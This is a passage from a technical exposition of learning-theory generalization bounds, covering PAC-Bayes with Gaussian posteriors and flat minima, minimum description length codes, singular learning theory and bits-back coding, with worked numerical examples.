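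Averaging over training sets shows what else affects the divergence. Let Q̄ be the average of the posteriors that a learner would produce from all possible training sets of the same size. Catoni gives the identity

E[KL(Q‖P)] = E[KL(Q‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P).

The term E[KL(Q‖Q̄)] measures how much the posterior depends on the particular training set. It equals the mutual information between the training set and a function drawn from Q. The term KL(Q̄‖P) is the extra complexity that results when the prior P differs from Q̄. The best prior on average is therefore Q̄, but computing it requires knowing the distribution D. Researchers often use part of the data to choose a better prior and compute the bound on the rest.

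### Gaussian posteriors and flat minima

The Gibbs posterior of a large network is hard to work with, so researchers usually choose a Gaussian instead. Let P be a Gaussian centred on w₀, for example the random weights at the start of training, with standard deviation σ for every weight. Let Q be a Gaussian of the same width centred on the trained weights w. Their densities at a point v differ only in the exponent, so

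ln(Q(v)/P(v)) = (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²) / (2σ²).

To get the divergence, we average this over v drawn from Q. Such a v is w plus random noise, and for d weights the squared length of the noise averages dσ². The average of ‖v − w‖² is therefore dσ², and the average of ‖v − w₀‖² is ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ². The noise terms cancel, leaving

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The divergence depends on the total distance the weights move during training, not directly on how many there are. If each of a million weights moves by a tenth of σ, the squared distance is 10,000σ² and the divergence is 5,000 nats, as in the worked example. This is about 0.007 bits per weight. If the network errs on 2 per cent of the training examples with noise added to its weights, the error limit of 0.134 applies to it.

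The cancellation depends on the two widths being equal. When Q has standard deviation s, the general formula in Alquier adds

(d/2)(s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)).

For a million weights, halving the width of Q but not of P would add about 318,000 nats, enough to make the bound vacuous.

A flat minimum is a region of low training error where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Doubling σ in both P and Q cuts the divergence in the example from 5,000 to 1,250 nats. If the minimum is flat enough that the noisy network's empirical risk stays at 0.02, the limit on its risk falls from 0.134 to 0.063. If the minimum is sharp and the noise raises the empirical risk to 0.10, the limit rises to 0.172. As with λ, the learner has to choose σ in advance or accept a slightly higher limit for trying several values.

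Flatness therefore helps by allowing a less precise choice of weights. Alquier considers this very important for applying the bounds to neural networks, because stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train them, tends to find flat minima.

But flatness depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. In a network whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function. Noise of a given size in the outgoing weights then changes the output more than before. The distance from w₀ changes too. Two weight vectors that make identical predictions can therefore have very different bounds.

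*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) splits the divergence between Q and P exactly into two parts. The first is the divergence between the distributions that Q and P give over predictive behaviours. The second is the average divergence between Q and P among weight vectors with the same behaviour. Only the distribution over behaviours affects the risk, so the second part comes only from redundancy among weight vectors. A posterior can make this part zero, without changing its predictions, by dividing its probability among equivalent vectors in the same proportions as the prior.

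For example, the 100 hidden units in a layer can be arranged in 100! orders without changing the function. If the prior treats these orders equally, concentrating the posterior near one of them may add up to ln(100!), or 364 nats, to the KL divergence. Removing this addition would lower the bound in the worked example only from 0.134 to 0.128, although other redundancies, such as the rescaling above, might matter more. The original bound is valid either way, but it may be larger than necessary.

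### From a random predictor to a single function

The guarantee covers the average risk over Q. With a limit of 0.134, some functions in Q could still have a much higher risk, although those with a risk above one half can make up at most 27 per cent of Q. The bound doesn't cover the trained weights at the centre of Q, which people normally use.

A majority vote weighted by Q is one way to get a deterministic predictor. If there are two possible labels and the vote is wrong on an example, at least half of Q must be wrong on it, so the vote's risk is at most twice R(Q), as Laviolette notes in *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*. In the worked example, the vote's risk is at most 0.268. Numerical predictions can be averaged instead. For a convex loss such as squared error, the risk of the averaged prediction is at most R(Q), by Jensen's inequality.

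The factor of two can be very pessimistic when the voters make different mistakes. Langford and colleagues simulate an example with 10,000 features, each of which independently agrees with the label with probability 0.75. A randomly chosen feature has a risk of 0.25, so the factor of two only limits the risk of the vote to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But a vote among all 10,000 features would almost never be wrong.

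Their own bound uses the margin, which is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. The proof replaces the full vote with a vote among N functions drawn from Q. When the margin is large, a vote among a few functions nearly always agrees with the full vote. The divergence for the N functions is N times KL(Q‖P). The risk of the full vote is then at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term that scales roughly as √(KL(Q‖P)/(θ²n)), ignoring logarithms. In the example, the margin is close to 0.5 on nearly every input, and an equal vote has zero divergence from a uniform prior.

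The simulation used between 10 and 150 training examples. With very few examples, AdaBoost, a standard method for building weighted votes, chose a single feature that happened to be right on all of them, which gave a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A vote weighted by a Gibbs posterior had a low divergence across the whole range.

Another option is to draw one function from Q and keep it. Disintegrated bounds apply to that function. They hold with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw, and they replace KL(Q‖P) with ln(Q(f)/P(f)) for the function drawn. In the linear form,

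R(f) ≤ r(f) + λ/(8n) + (ln(Q(f)/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Catoni (2007) and Blanchard and Fleuret (2007). The proof needs only a small change, applying Markov's inequality to the training set and the draw from Q together. But the bound no longer holds for all posteriors at once, so the designer must choose a rule for turning data into Q before seeing the data.

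Viallard and colleagues warn that the log ratio can vary greatly from draw to draw. The variation is manageable when Q and P are Gaussians of equal width, because the log ratio then has mean KL(Q‖P) and standard deviation √(2 KL(Q‖P)). If the divergence is 5,000 nats, the standard deviation is 100 nats, and about 95 per cent of draws fall between 4,800 and 5,200 nats. Over that range, the kl version would give an error limit between 0.131 and 0.138 for a function that errs on 2 per cent of the training examples.

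The log ratio is harder to compute for a Gibbs posterior, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and that requires a sum or integral over the whole class. Viallard and colleagues write the posterior as Q(f) ∝ e^(−μ(f)), where μ can be any measure that the designer chooses, such as the size of the weights. They draw a second function f′ from the prior and replace the log ratio with

μ(f′) − μ(f) + ln(P(f′)/P(f)),

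in which the unknown constant cancels. In exchange, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(4/δ²), which raises that term from 3.0 to 7.4 nats when δ = 0.05.

Disintegrated bounds still need some randomness when the prior is continuous. If Q puts all its probability on the trained weight vector, the log ratio is infinite, as the divergence was. To use the bound, the learner has to add noise to the trained weights and keep the resulting network.

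## How does minimum description length measure the cost of learning?

The Occam bound counts the bits in the learned function and treats its training errors separately. Minimum description length (MDL) measures both in bits and adds them. In Rissanen's original version, the learner chooses the function f that minimises

L(f) + L(data | f).

L(f) is the length of the function's codeword, as before, and L(data | f) is the number of bits needed to describe the data to someone who already has f. A two-part code sends the codeword for f, then this description of the data.

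MDL and the Occam bound can select different functions. Suppose the receiver already has the inputs, and consider the earlier 1,000-bit rule that errs on 10 per cent of 60,000 labels. Listing its errors takes 28,100 bits, for a total of 29,100. A 10,000-bit rule that errs on 5 per cent needs only 17,200 bits to list its errors, for a total of 27,200, so MDL selects the longer rule. The Occam bound on risk is lower for the shorter rule, at 0.18 compared with 0.29. Unlike the Occam bound, MDL compares only code lengths, and connecting them to risk requires a further theorem.

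MDL usually works with functions that output probabilities. If f gives an outcome probability p, encoding that outcome takes −log₂ p bits, so L(data | f) is the total log loss of f. Engineers minimise this loss, also called cross-entropy, when they train classifiers and language models.

### Four codes for a hundred coin flips

Suppose that 100 flips of a coin give 70 heads. A code built for a fair coin spends one bit per flip, or 100 bits. A code built for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 takes

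70 log₂(1/0.7) + 30 log₂(1/0.3) = 88.1 bits,

and no other bias gives a smaller number. But the receiver doesn't know in advance that the best bias is 0.7, so this is a benchmark and not a usable code. A universal code is a single code, agreed in advance, that comes close to the benchmark whichever coin turns out to fit best. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe several kinds, including the four below.

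A two-part code sends a bias and then the flips. The sender can't transmit a real number exactly, so the sender and receiver agree on a grid of possible biases. With the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, naming one takes 3.3 bits. The best of these is 0.65, which encodes the flips in 88.9 bits and brings the total to 92.3. A grid of 101 values from 0 to 1 would include 0.7, but naming it would take 6.7 bits and raise the total to 94.8.

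A Bayesian mixture code avoids naming a bias. It averages the probability of the whole sequence over a prior w on the bias θ, and the code length is

−log₂ ∫ θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰ w(θ) dθ.

With a uniform prior, the mixture code takes 91.3 bits. It is shorter than the two-part code because it adds up the probability contributed by every bias that fits the data reasonably well, whereas the two-part code uses only one bias.

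The prequential code gets its name from "predictive sequential". Philip Dawid and Rissanen each published the idea in 1984. The sender encodes each flip using a prediction based on the flips already sent. The receiver has those flips too and can make the same prediction, so the sender doesn't have to send a bias. Laplace's rule makes the prediction by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts, so after m flips with h heads the predicted probability of heads is (h + 1)/(m + 2). Without these additions, the prediction would be the observed frequency, which after one head gives tails a probability of zero, and a tail would then take infinitely many bits. With Laplace's rule, the first flip takes one bit, and if it is a head, a second head takes 0.58 bits. The predicted probabilities for the whole sequence multiply to 70! × 30!/101!, whatever order the heads come in. This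 equals the integral for the uniform prior, so the prequential code also takes 91.3 bits.

Any distribution over sequences gives a prediction for the next item. Conversely, we can multiply the probabilities a prediction strategy assigns to successive items to get a distribution over sequences, so the strategy's total log loss is always a code length.

Normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987, starts from the benchmark itself. For every possible sequence x, let p̂(x) be the probability that the best-fitting coin for x gives to x. These numbers add up to more than 1, because each sequence gets its own coin. Dividing by their sum turns them into a distribution:

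p(x) = p̂(x) / Σ p̂(y), with y running over all sequences of the same length.

For 100 flips, the sum is 13.2. NML therefore takes log₂ 13.2, or 3.7 bits, more than the benchmark, for a total of 91.9.

### Regret as a measure of complexity

The regret of a code on a dataset is how many more bits it takes than the best-fitting function in hindsight. The table gives the regret of each code for 70 heads and for 100 heads. It also includes a prequential code that adds half a head and half a tail instead of one of each, which is equivalent to a mixture with the Jeffreys prior.

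| Code | Regret for 70 heads (bits) | Regret for 100 heads (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 11.87 | 100 |
| Two-part, ten-value grid | 4.13 | 10.72 |
| Uniform mixture, or Laplace's rule | 3.13 | 6.66 |
| Jeffreys mixture, or adding halves | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 3.72 | 3.72 |

NML has the same regret on every sequence, and no code has a lower regret in the worst case. Any code that uses a different distribution must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, because both distributions sum to 1, and its regret on that sequence is higher. The uniform mixture has a lower regret than NML for 70 heads, but a much higher one when every flip is a head.

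The worst-case regret, log₂ Σ p̂(y), therefore depends only on the family of functions and the number of examples. Grünwald and Roos call it the model complexity. If the family contains a single coin, the sum is 1 and the complexity is zero. If the family can give every sequence of 100 flips a probability of 1, the sum is 2¹⁰⁰ and the complexity is 100 bits, so the family fits every sequence but can't compress any of them. The biased coins, with a sum of 13.2, count as roughly 13 distinguishable coins at this sample size, even though θ can take infinitely many values.

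The complexity lets MDL compare families of different sizes. The family with only the fair coin always takes 100 bits. With NML, the family of all coins takes fewer than 100 bits only if there are at least 62 heads or 62 tails. At 55 heads, the best bias saves 0.7 bits, less than the 3.7 bits of complexity, so MDL keeps the fair coin. Comparing only the fit would reject the fair coin whenever the number of heads wasn't exactly 50.

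A large saving is also ordinary statistical evidence against the fair coin. If the coin is fair, any code fixed in advance saves K bits or more with probability at most 2^(−K). The uniform mixture saves 8.7 bits on the 70 heads, and the probability of saving that much with a fair coin is less than 1 in 400.

None of these calculations assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, or even that the flips are random. Rissanen considered this an advantage and thought the idea of a "true" model was misguided. NML has practical limits. The sum is infinite for many families on unbounded data, including normal distributions with unknown mean, unless the user adds a weighting function that favours some parameter values. For a large neural network, computing the sum would require finding the best fit to every possible labelling of the data.

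### Why regret grows with the logarithm of the sample size

The two-part code shows how complexity depends on the number of parameters. Suppose that a single parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and that the grid has spacing s. Naming a grid point takes ln(1/s) nats. Near the best fit, moving θ by a distance e raises the total log loss on n examples by about nIe²/2, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the log loss curves. Rounding to the grid gives an average e² of s²/12, so the total regret is about

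ln(1/s) + nIs²/24.

A finer grid raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at s = √(12/(nI)), where it equals ½ ln n plus a constant. The sender should therefore specify each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, because the data can't distinguish finer differences. Four times as much data justifies one more bit per parameter. With k parameters, the regret is

(k/2) log n + a constant.

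This formula holds for "regular" families, in which different parameter values give different distributions and the log loss curves upwards in every direction around the best fit. It isn't specific to the two-part code. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, showed that normalised maximum likelihood, mixture and predictive codes all reach the same length, up to terms that vanish as the data grow. For NML, the expansion including the constant is

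(k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

For the coin, the integral equals π, and the formula gives a complexity of 3.65 bits at 100 flips, close to the exact 3.72. At 10,000 flips, the complexity is only 7.0 bits, so the complexity per flip falls from 0.037 bits to 0.0007.

### Neural networks and the learning coefficient

The derivation above fails for neural networks because they are not regular. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The log loss is then flat in those directions, so the Fisher information matrix has no inverse. If we applied the formula anyway to a network with a million weights and 60,000 examples, (k/2) log₂ n would be about 7.9 million bits. Listing 60,000 two-way labels takes only 60,000 bits, so the formula would imply that the network can't compress the labels.

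Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count of parameters with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number of at least 1. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in the linear PAC-Bayes bound.) In a regular family with d parameters, the set is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In a singular family, λ can be much smaller.

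Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both weights between −1 and 1, and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is then proportional to (ab)². If we take the constant as 1 and allow an excess loss of at most ε = 0.0001, the good enough weights are those with |ab| ≤ 0.01. They fill 5.6 per cent of the square of possible weights, and specifying a region of that size takes 4.2 bits. If the excess loss were a² + b² instead, the good enough weights would form a small disc, which would take 13.6 bits to specify. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 adds 6.6 bits for the disc but only 2.8 for the product. The disc has λ = 1, while the product has λ = ½ with a multiplicity of 2.

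Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a theorem about codes. The sender and receiver agree on a finite set of representative functions, and a function's codeword is shorter when more of the weight space computes something close to it. The length is the logarithm of the total volume divided by V(ε). With n examples, a suitable ε is about 1/n, since the total excess loss then stays constant as n grows. If the family contains the distribution that produced the data, and some technical conditions hold, the extra length compared with a code built for that distribution is

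λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

So λ replaces k/2. Unlike k/2, it depends on the target as well as the network, because different targets leave different amounts of the weight space free.

Urdshals and colleagues also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints saved throughout training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded how many values a model needed to keep the increase in its loss below 0.5. They compared this number with an estimate of λ around each checkpoint's weights, and found that checkpoints with larger estimates needed more values. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted the relation with an R² of 0.98, although the fit left out some checkpoints. This is good evidence that the estimates track compressibility, but weaker evidence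 about λ itself, because the theory defines λ in the limit of small ε and a loss increase of 0.5 is far from that limit. The estimates also depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers.

The same quantity appears in PAC-Bayes. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the excess risk of a Gibbs posterior, meaning its average risk minus the lowest risk in the family. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

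(λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C) / n.

The learning coefficient appears in the bound because the complexity of a Gibbs posterior depends on V(ε), the prior probability of low-risk functions. The proof requires the variance of the excess loss to be small when its mean is small, as with noiseless or mildly noisy data. This condition is also why the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

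For a network of rectified linear units trained on a target that a smaller network can compute exactly, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however large the trained one is. That would explain why extra parameters do so little harm, provided the constant C stays small as the network grows. C doesn't depend on n, but it can depend on the size of the network. In Wang and Yang's other example, a learner fills in the missing entries of a 1,000 × 100 table by modeling it as a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10. If the true table has rank 2, λ is 1,490, while half the number of parameters is 5,500. With 100,000 observations, λ ln n is about 17,000. But their upper limit on C grows in proportion to the square of the inner dimension times the sum of the table's sides, which is 110,000 here before a further logarithmic factor. The bound is therefore a better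 guide to how the risk falls as data accumulate than to the risk at a realistic sample size.

### Measuring the description length of trained networks

Singular learning theory explains how a large network could have a short description, and an experiment had already found short codes in practice. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagined that Alice and Bob both have a set of images and Alice must send Bob the labels. They used the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the 50,000 of CIFAR10. Both sets have ten categories, so a uniform code takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per label.

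They compared two-part, variational and prequential codes. A variational code approximates a Bayesian mixture. Its length is the average log loss under Q, which is usually a Gaussian, plus the KL(Q‖P) term from the PAC-Bayes bounds. For the prequential code, Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Alice and Bob then each train the same network on that block, with the same random seed. Alice uses the trained network to encode the next block, and Bob uses it to decode that block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has the rest. Bob can therefore train the same network without Alice sending any weights.

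| Code | MNIST (thousand bits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR10 (thousand bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they count only the weights. Even so, they far exceed the length of the uniform code. The prequential code compresses the MNIST labels to 2 per cent of their uniform length and the CIFAR10 labels to 27 per cent, and these totals include the whole cost of learning. (For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's text gives slightly different figures, 24.1 thousand bits and 95.5 per cent accuracy.)

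The gap between the variational and prequential codes was surprising because variational training directly minimises the length of its own code. In a regular family, the two-part, mixture and prequential codes would all have about the same length. Blier and Ollivier did not determine the cause. A variational code is longer than the exact mixture code by the KL divergence between Q and the exact Bayesian posterior, so a Gaussian that fits the posterior badly would lengthen the code. Imperfect optimisation could also contribute, or the exact mixture code itself might be long. They thought the prior was an unlikely cause because they had tried several with similar results. Whatever the cause, a large KL(Q‖P) for a Gaussian doesn't show that a network has learned something complicated.

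The prequential code wastes bits early in the transmission, because large networks predict badly when they have seen few examples, and those bits stay in the total. On CIFAR10, the best network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its running total didn't fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this waste by switching between models during transmission, for example between copies trained for different lengths of time.

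Total code length distinguishes learning from memorising, which training error alone doesn't do. Random labels are almost always incompressible, even for a code that uses the images. When Blier and Ollivier trained a variational network on randomly labelled MNIST images, the code length settled at the length of a uniform code and KL(Q‖P) fell to zero.

Blier and Ollivier estimate how much of a prequential code describes the network by subtracting the final network's log loss on all the labels from the code length. The subtracted part describes what the trained network still can't predict about the labels, and they interpret the remainder as information that the weights hold about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a network that reaches its final loss faster has a shorter description.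 Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that interpreting the remainder as information in the weights was only heuristic, since every bit of the message encodes a label. They supply a proof for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

### What does a short code guarantee about risk?

Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover connected code length to risk for two-part codes in 1991. Suppose the data come independently from a distribution p, and each candidate distribution q has a description length L(q), here in nats. Their index of resolvability, in the form given by Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, is

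min over q of [L(q)/n + KL(p‖q)].

The index is small if some candidate is both short and close to p, even if it doesn't equal p. With more data, a longer and more accurate candidate becomes worthwhile.

Brinda and Klusowski (2017), in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties*, give a short proof that the index bounds the error of the distribution q̂ that the learner selects. They measure error by the Bhattacharyya divergence D(p, q) = 2 ln(1/A), where A is the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) over x drawn from p. This divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and never exceeds KL(p‖q).

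For a fixed q, multiply the ratios √(q(x)/p(x)) over all n examples and divide by Aⁿ. The result has an average of 1 over training sets. Now weight these quantities by e^(−L(q)/2) and add them up over all candidates. If the weights sum to at most 1, the total averages at most 1, and by Jensen's inequality its logarithm averages at most zero. The term for q̂ is no larger than the total, so its logarithm also averages at most zero. Doubling and rearranging gives

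n E[D(p, q̂)] ≤ E[Σ ln(p(xᵢ)/q̂(xᵢ)) + L(q̂)].

The right-hand side is the redundancy of the two-part code, which is its expected extra length compared with a code built for p. Since the learner chose q̂ to minimise total length, the redundancy is at most n KL(p‖q) + L(q) for every fixed q. Dividing by n gives the index of resolvability. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) derives Barron and Cover's theorem as a special case of a more general bound and sums it up as "data compression implies learning".

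For example, suppose a coin has a bias of 0.7 and the learner uses the ten-value grid. The proof requires L(q) to be at least twice the length of a prefix codeword, so L(q) is 2 ln 10, or 4.6 nats. The nearest grid values have a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats per flip from the true bias. After 100 flips, the index is 0.052 nats, mostly because of the description length. After 10,000 flips, it falls to 0.006, and nearly all of that is the grid's error. Using the 101-value grid at that point would reduce the index to 0.0009.

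The doubling matters because with the single code lengths of ordinary MDL, the weights e^(−L(q)/2) can have an infinite sum. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* describes the heavier penalty as a change that makes the method more stable. For regular families, the guarantee shrinks as (log n)/n, slightly slower than the best possible rate of 1/n. Brinda and Klusowski use a more general version of the proof to obtain the 1/n rate under additional conditions.

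Prequential codes lead to a guarantee by a simpler route. Let fᵢ be the function learned from the first i examples. The next example is new to fᵢ, so its expected log loss is the risk of fᵢ, measured in bits. The expected length of the whole code is therefore the sum of the expected risks of f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁. It also equals the expected log loss of the best function in hindsight plus the expected regret. The best function in hindsight has at most the log loss of any function g chosen in advance, which gives

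average of E[R(fᵢ)] ≤ R(g) + E[regret]/n.

Over 100 flips, the regret of Laplace's rule is never more than 6.7 bits. Coding the flips with this rule therefore requires on average at most 0.067 bits per flip more than coding them with knowledge of the coin's bias.

Log loss also limits the number of wrong answers. If a classifier's most probable label is wrong, it gave the correct label a probability of at most one half, so that label took at least one bit to send. The number of errors therefore can't exceed the number of bits sent. On MNIST, the 4,100 bits imply at most 4,100 errors in 60,000 predictions, an error rate below 7 per cent. On CIFAR10, 45,300 bits for 50,000 labels give a limit of 91 per cent, slightly above the 90 per cent error rate of random guessing among ten categories.

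These results apply to the average over all the functions learned along the way, including the early ones trained on little data. To use them, a learner can pick one of the functions at random or, since log loss is convex, average their predicted probabilities. People normally use the last function, which is usually the best. In a regular family with k parameters, a regret of (k/2) ln n suggests that the last function's excess risk is about k/(2n), because adding up k/(2i) for i from 1 to n gives about (k/2) ln n. But Grünwald and Roos describe the expected error at a particular sample size as an open problem. A training method that worked at every step except the last could still have a short code, because one badly predicted label adds little to the total.

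## When do PAC-Bayes and description length agree, and when does the shortest description mislead?

PAC-Bayes and MDL agree exactly when the loss is log loss and the learner gives a bit of complexity the same weight as a bit of data. Both then minimise the expected log loss under Q plus KL(Q‖P). They differ when the aim is to make few errors and the model misdescribes the noise in the labels. Minimising total description length can then leave the risk needlessly high, however much data the learner gets.

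### Sending a random function for KL(Q‖P) bits

KL(Q‖P) can be understood as the length of a message. Suppose a sender draws a weight from Q and transmits it, followed by the training labels. Stating the weight precisely takes many bits in a code built from P, but *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) showed that the sender can recover most of those bits. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the idea to a 1990 paper by Wallace.

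Drawing a weight from Q requires random bits. The sender can take these from a second message that the receiver also wants, such as a compressed photograph, since well-compressed files look random. The sender transmits the chosen weight, then the labels, encoded using that weight. The receiver already has the inputs, so it now has the whole training set and can run the same learning algorithm to obtain Q. From Q and the weight, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used, and so recovers part of the photograph without the sender transmitting it separately.

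If the sender rounds weights to a small tolerance t and P and Q are densities, naming the weight w takes −log P(w) − log t bits, and the sender gets back −log Q(w) − log t. The tolerance cancels, and the average difference is KL(Q‖P). In the earlier example of 70 heads in 100 flips, with a uniform prior and the Bayesian posterior as Q, naming one of 1,024 possible biases takes 10 bits. The sender gets back 7.6 on average, for a net length of 2.4 bits. With a million possible biases, the sender uses 20 bits and gets back 17.6, so the net length is still 2.4.

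Hinton and van Camp trained networks with Gaussian noise in their weights by minimizing this description length. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the predictions worse, so the labels take more bits. The PAC-Bayes bounds for flat minima involve the same trade-off.

### The identity behind the agreement

Let M be the probability that a Bayesian mixture over P gives to the data, and let B be the Bayesian posterior. By Bayes' rule, the prior probability of f times the probability f gives to the data equals B(f) times M. Taking logarithms and averaging over any Q gives

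E_Q[L(data | f)] + KL(Q‖P) = −log M + KL(Q‖B).

The left-hand side is the length of the bits-back message. This length is at least −log M, the length of the mixture code, and equals it only when Q is the Bayesian posterior. The table shows this for the 70 heads, with a uniform prior.

| Q | Data (bits) | KL(Q‖P) (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior itself | 144.27 | 0 | 144.27 |
| Uniform between 0.65 and 0.75 | 88.42 | 3.32 | 91.74 |
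| Bayesian posterior | 88.84 | 2.42 | 91.26 |

The last total is the length of the mixture code from the previous section. The interval from 0.65 to 0.75 takes 0.48 bits more, which is its divergence from the Bayesian posterior.

Statisticians call M the marginal likelihood and use it to compare models. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) connects it to risk bounds. If the loss is log loss and λ = n, minimising the linear PAC-Bayes bound is the same as minimising n r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), which is the total in the table measured in nats. The Q that minimises this total is the Bayesian posterior. Among families of functions with the same range of losses, the one with the lowest bound also has the highest marginal likelihood and the shortest mixture code.

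The bound can still be useless. The proof requires log loss to lie between two limits a and b, so the prior must exclude functions that give any outcome a probability near zero. With λ = n, Hoeffding's inequality also adds a constant of (b − a)²/8 to the bound, which does not shrink with more data. (Germain and colleagues use a constant four times as large.) For coins with a bias between 0.05 and 0.95, the constant is 1.08 nats, which already exceeds the loss of 0.69 nats per flip from predicting with a fair coin. Catoni's form is sharper, but for a coin with a bias of 0.7 it levels off at about 1.38 nats, still above the fair coin's loss.

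Setting λ = √n makes the constant shrink towards zero, and at 10,000 flips it is 0.011. But the best Q is then no longer the Bayesian posterior, because the data count for only 1/√n as much as before. So neither version of the bound both agrees exactly with MDL and converges to the true risk.

Peter Grünwald and Nishant Mehta extend the connection to other bounded losses in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity*. They turn each function f into a probability distribution by multiplying the true probability of each example by e^(−ηx) and rescaling. Here x is the extra loss of f on that example compared with the best function, and η is a learning rate that sets how strongly losses count. For a learner that minimises empirical risk, their complexity measure is the regret of a normalised maximum likelihood code for these distributions, and Rademacher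 complexity bounds it from above. For a learner with a prior and a posterior, KL(Q‖P) bounds the complexity from above. Each choice of code gives its own bound on excess risk. Because the distributions depend on the unknown source of the data, the result is more useful for proving how fast learners improve than for computing a bound from a training set.

### Describing labels instead of functions

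Blum and Langford's *PAC-MDL Bounds* (2003) unified several bounds by counting the bits needed to send labels to someone who already has the inputs. They pool the training and test examples and split them at random. A description is any string that, together with all the unlabelled inputs, determines a label for every example in the pool. As in the Occam bound, each description σ has a prior weight P(σ), and the weights sum to at most 1.

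The random split determines how many of a fixed description's errors fall in the test set. The PAC-MDL bound rules out any number of test errors so large that a random split would produce it with probability below P(σ)δ. If the training and test sets are the same size and the description makes b errors in total, all of them fall in the test set with probability at most 2^(−b). With δ = 0.05, a description of L bits with no training errors therefore makes at most L + 4 test errors, or roughly one per bit. For 1,000 bits and 60,000 test examples, the test error rate is at most 1.7 per cent.

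Because a description can refer to the inputs, it can be short even if the function's parameters have infinitely many digits. A real-valued threshold can label 120,000 distinct numbers in only 120,001 ways, so 17 bits are enough to identify the labelling. With 60,000 examples in each of the training and test sets and no training errors, the bound allows at most 21 test errors. The VC dimension also limits the number of labellings for more complicated classes. Langford's list of papers, *prediction bounds*, includes PAC-Bayes, Occam bounds and sample compression, in which a few stored examples determine the whole classifier. It also mentions very tight PAC-MDL bounds for clustering.

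### Can prequential regret supply the description length?

A PAC-MDL bound for a neural network needs a short description of what the network learned. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang and colleagues try to get one from the regret of a prequential code, measured against the final network. They prove that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, using a code based on the distribution of weights that the training algorithm would produce from the same inputs as the labels and the randomness in training vary.

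The proof requires an interpolation condition. The final network must give the training labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer would give them knowing the inputs, the final weights and the training algorithm. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its training data almost perfectly and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises the labels so thoroughly that the observer could recover them from the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network. It also seems hard to satisfy with deterministic training, since changing one label would normally change at least the last digits of some weights.

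The description length in this theorem is the mutual information between the labels and the weights given the inputs, so it can't exceed the uncertainty about the labels that remains after seeing the inputs. If each photograph determines its label, the length is zero, and the regret consists of the extra bits needed because earlier networks predicted poorly.

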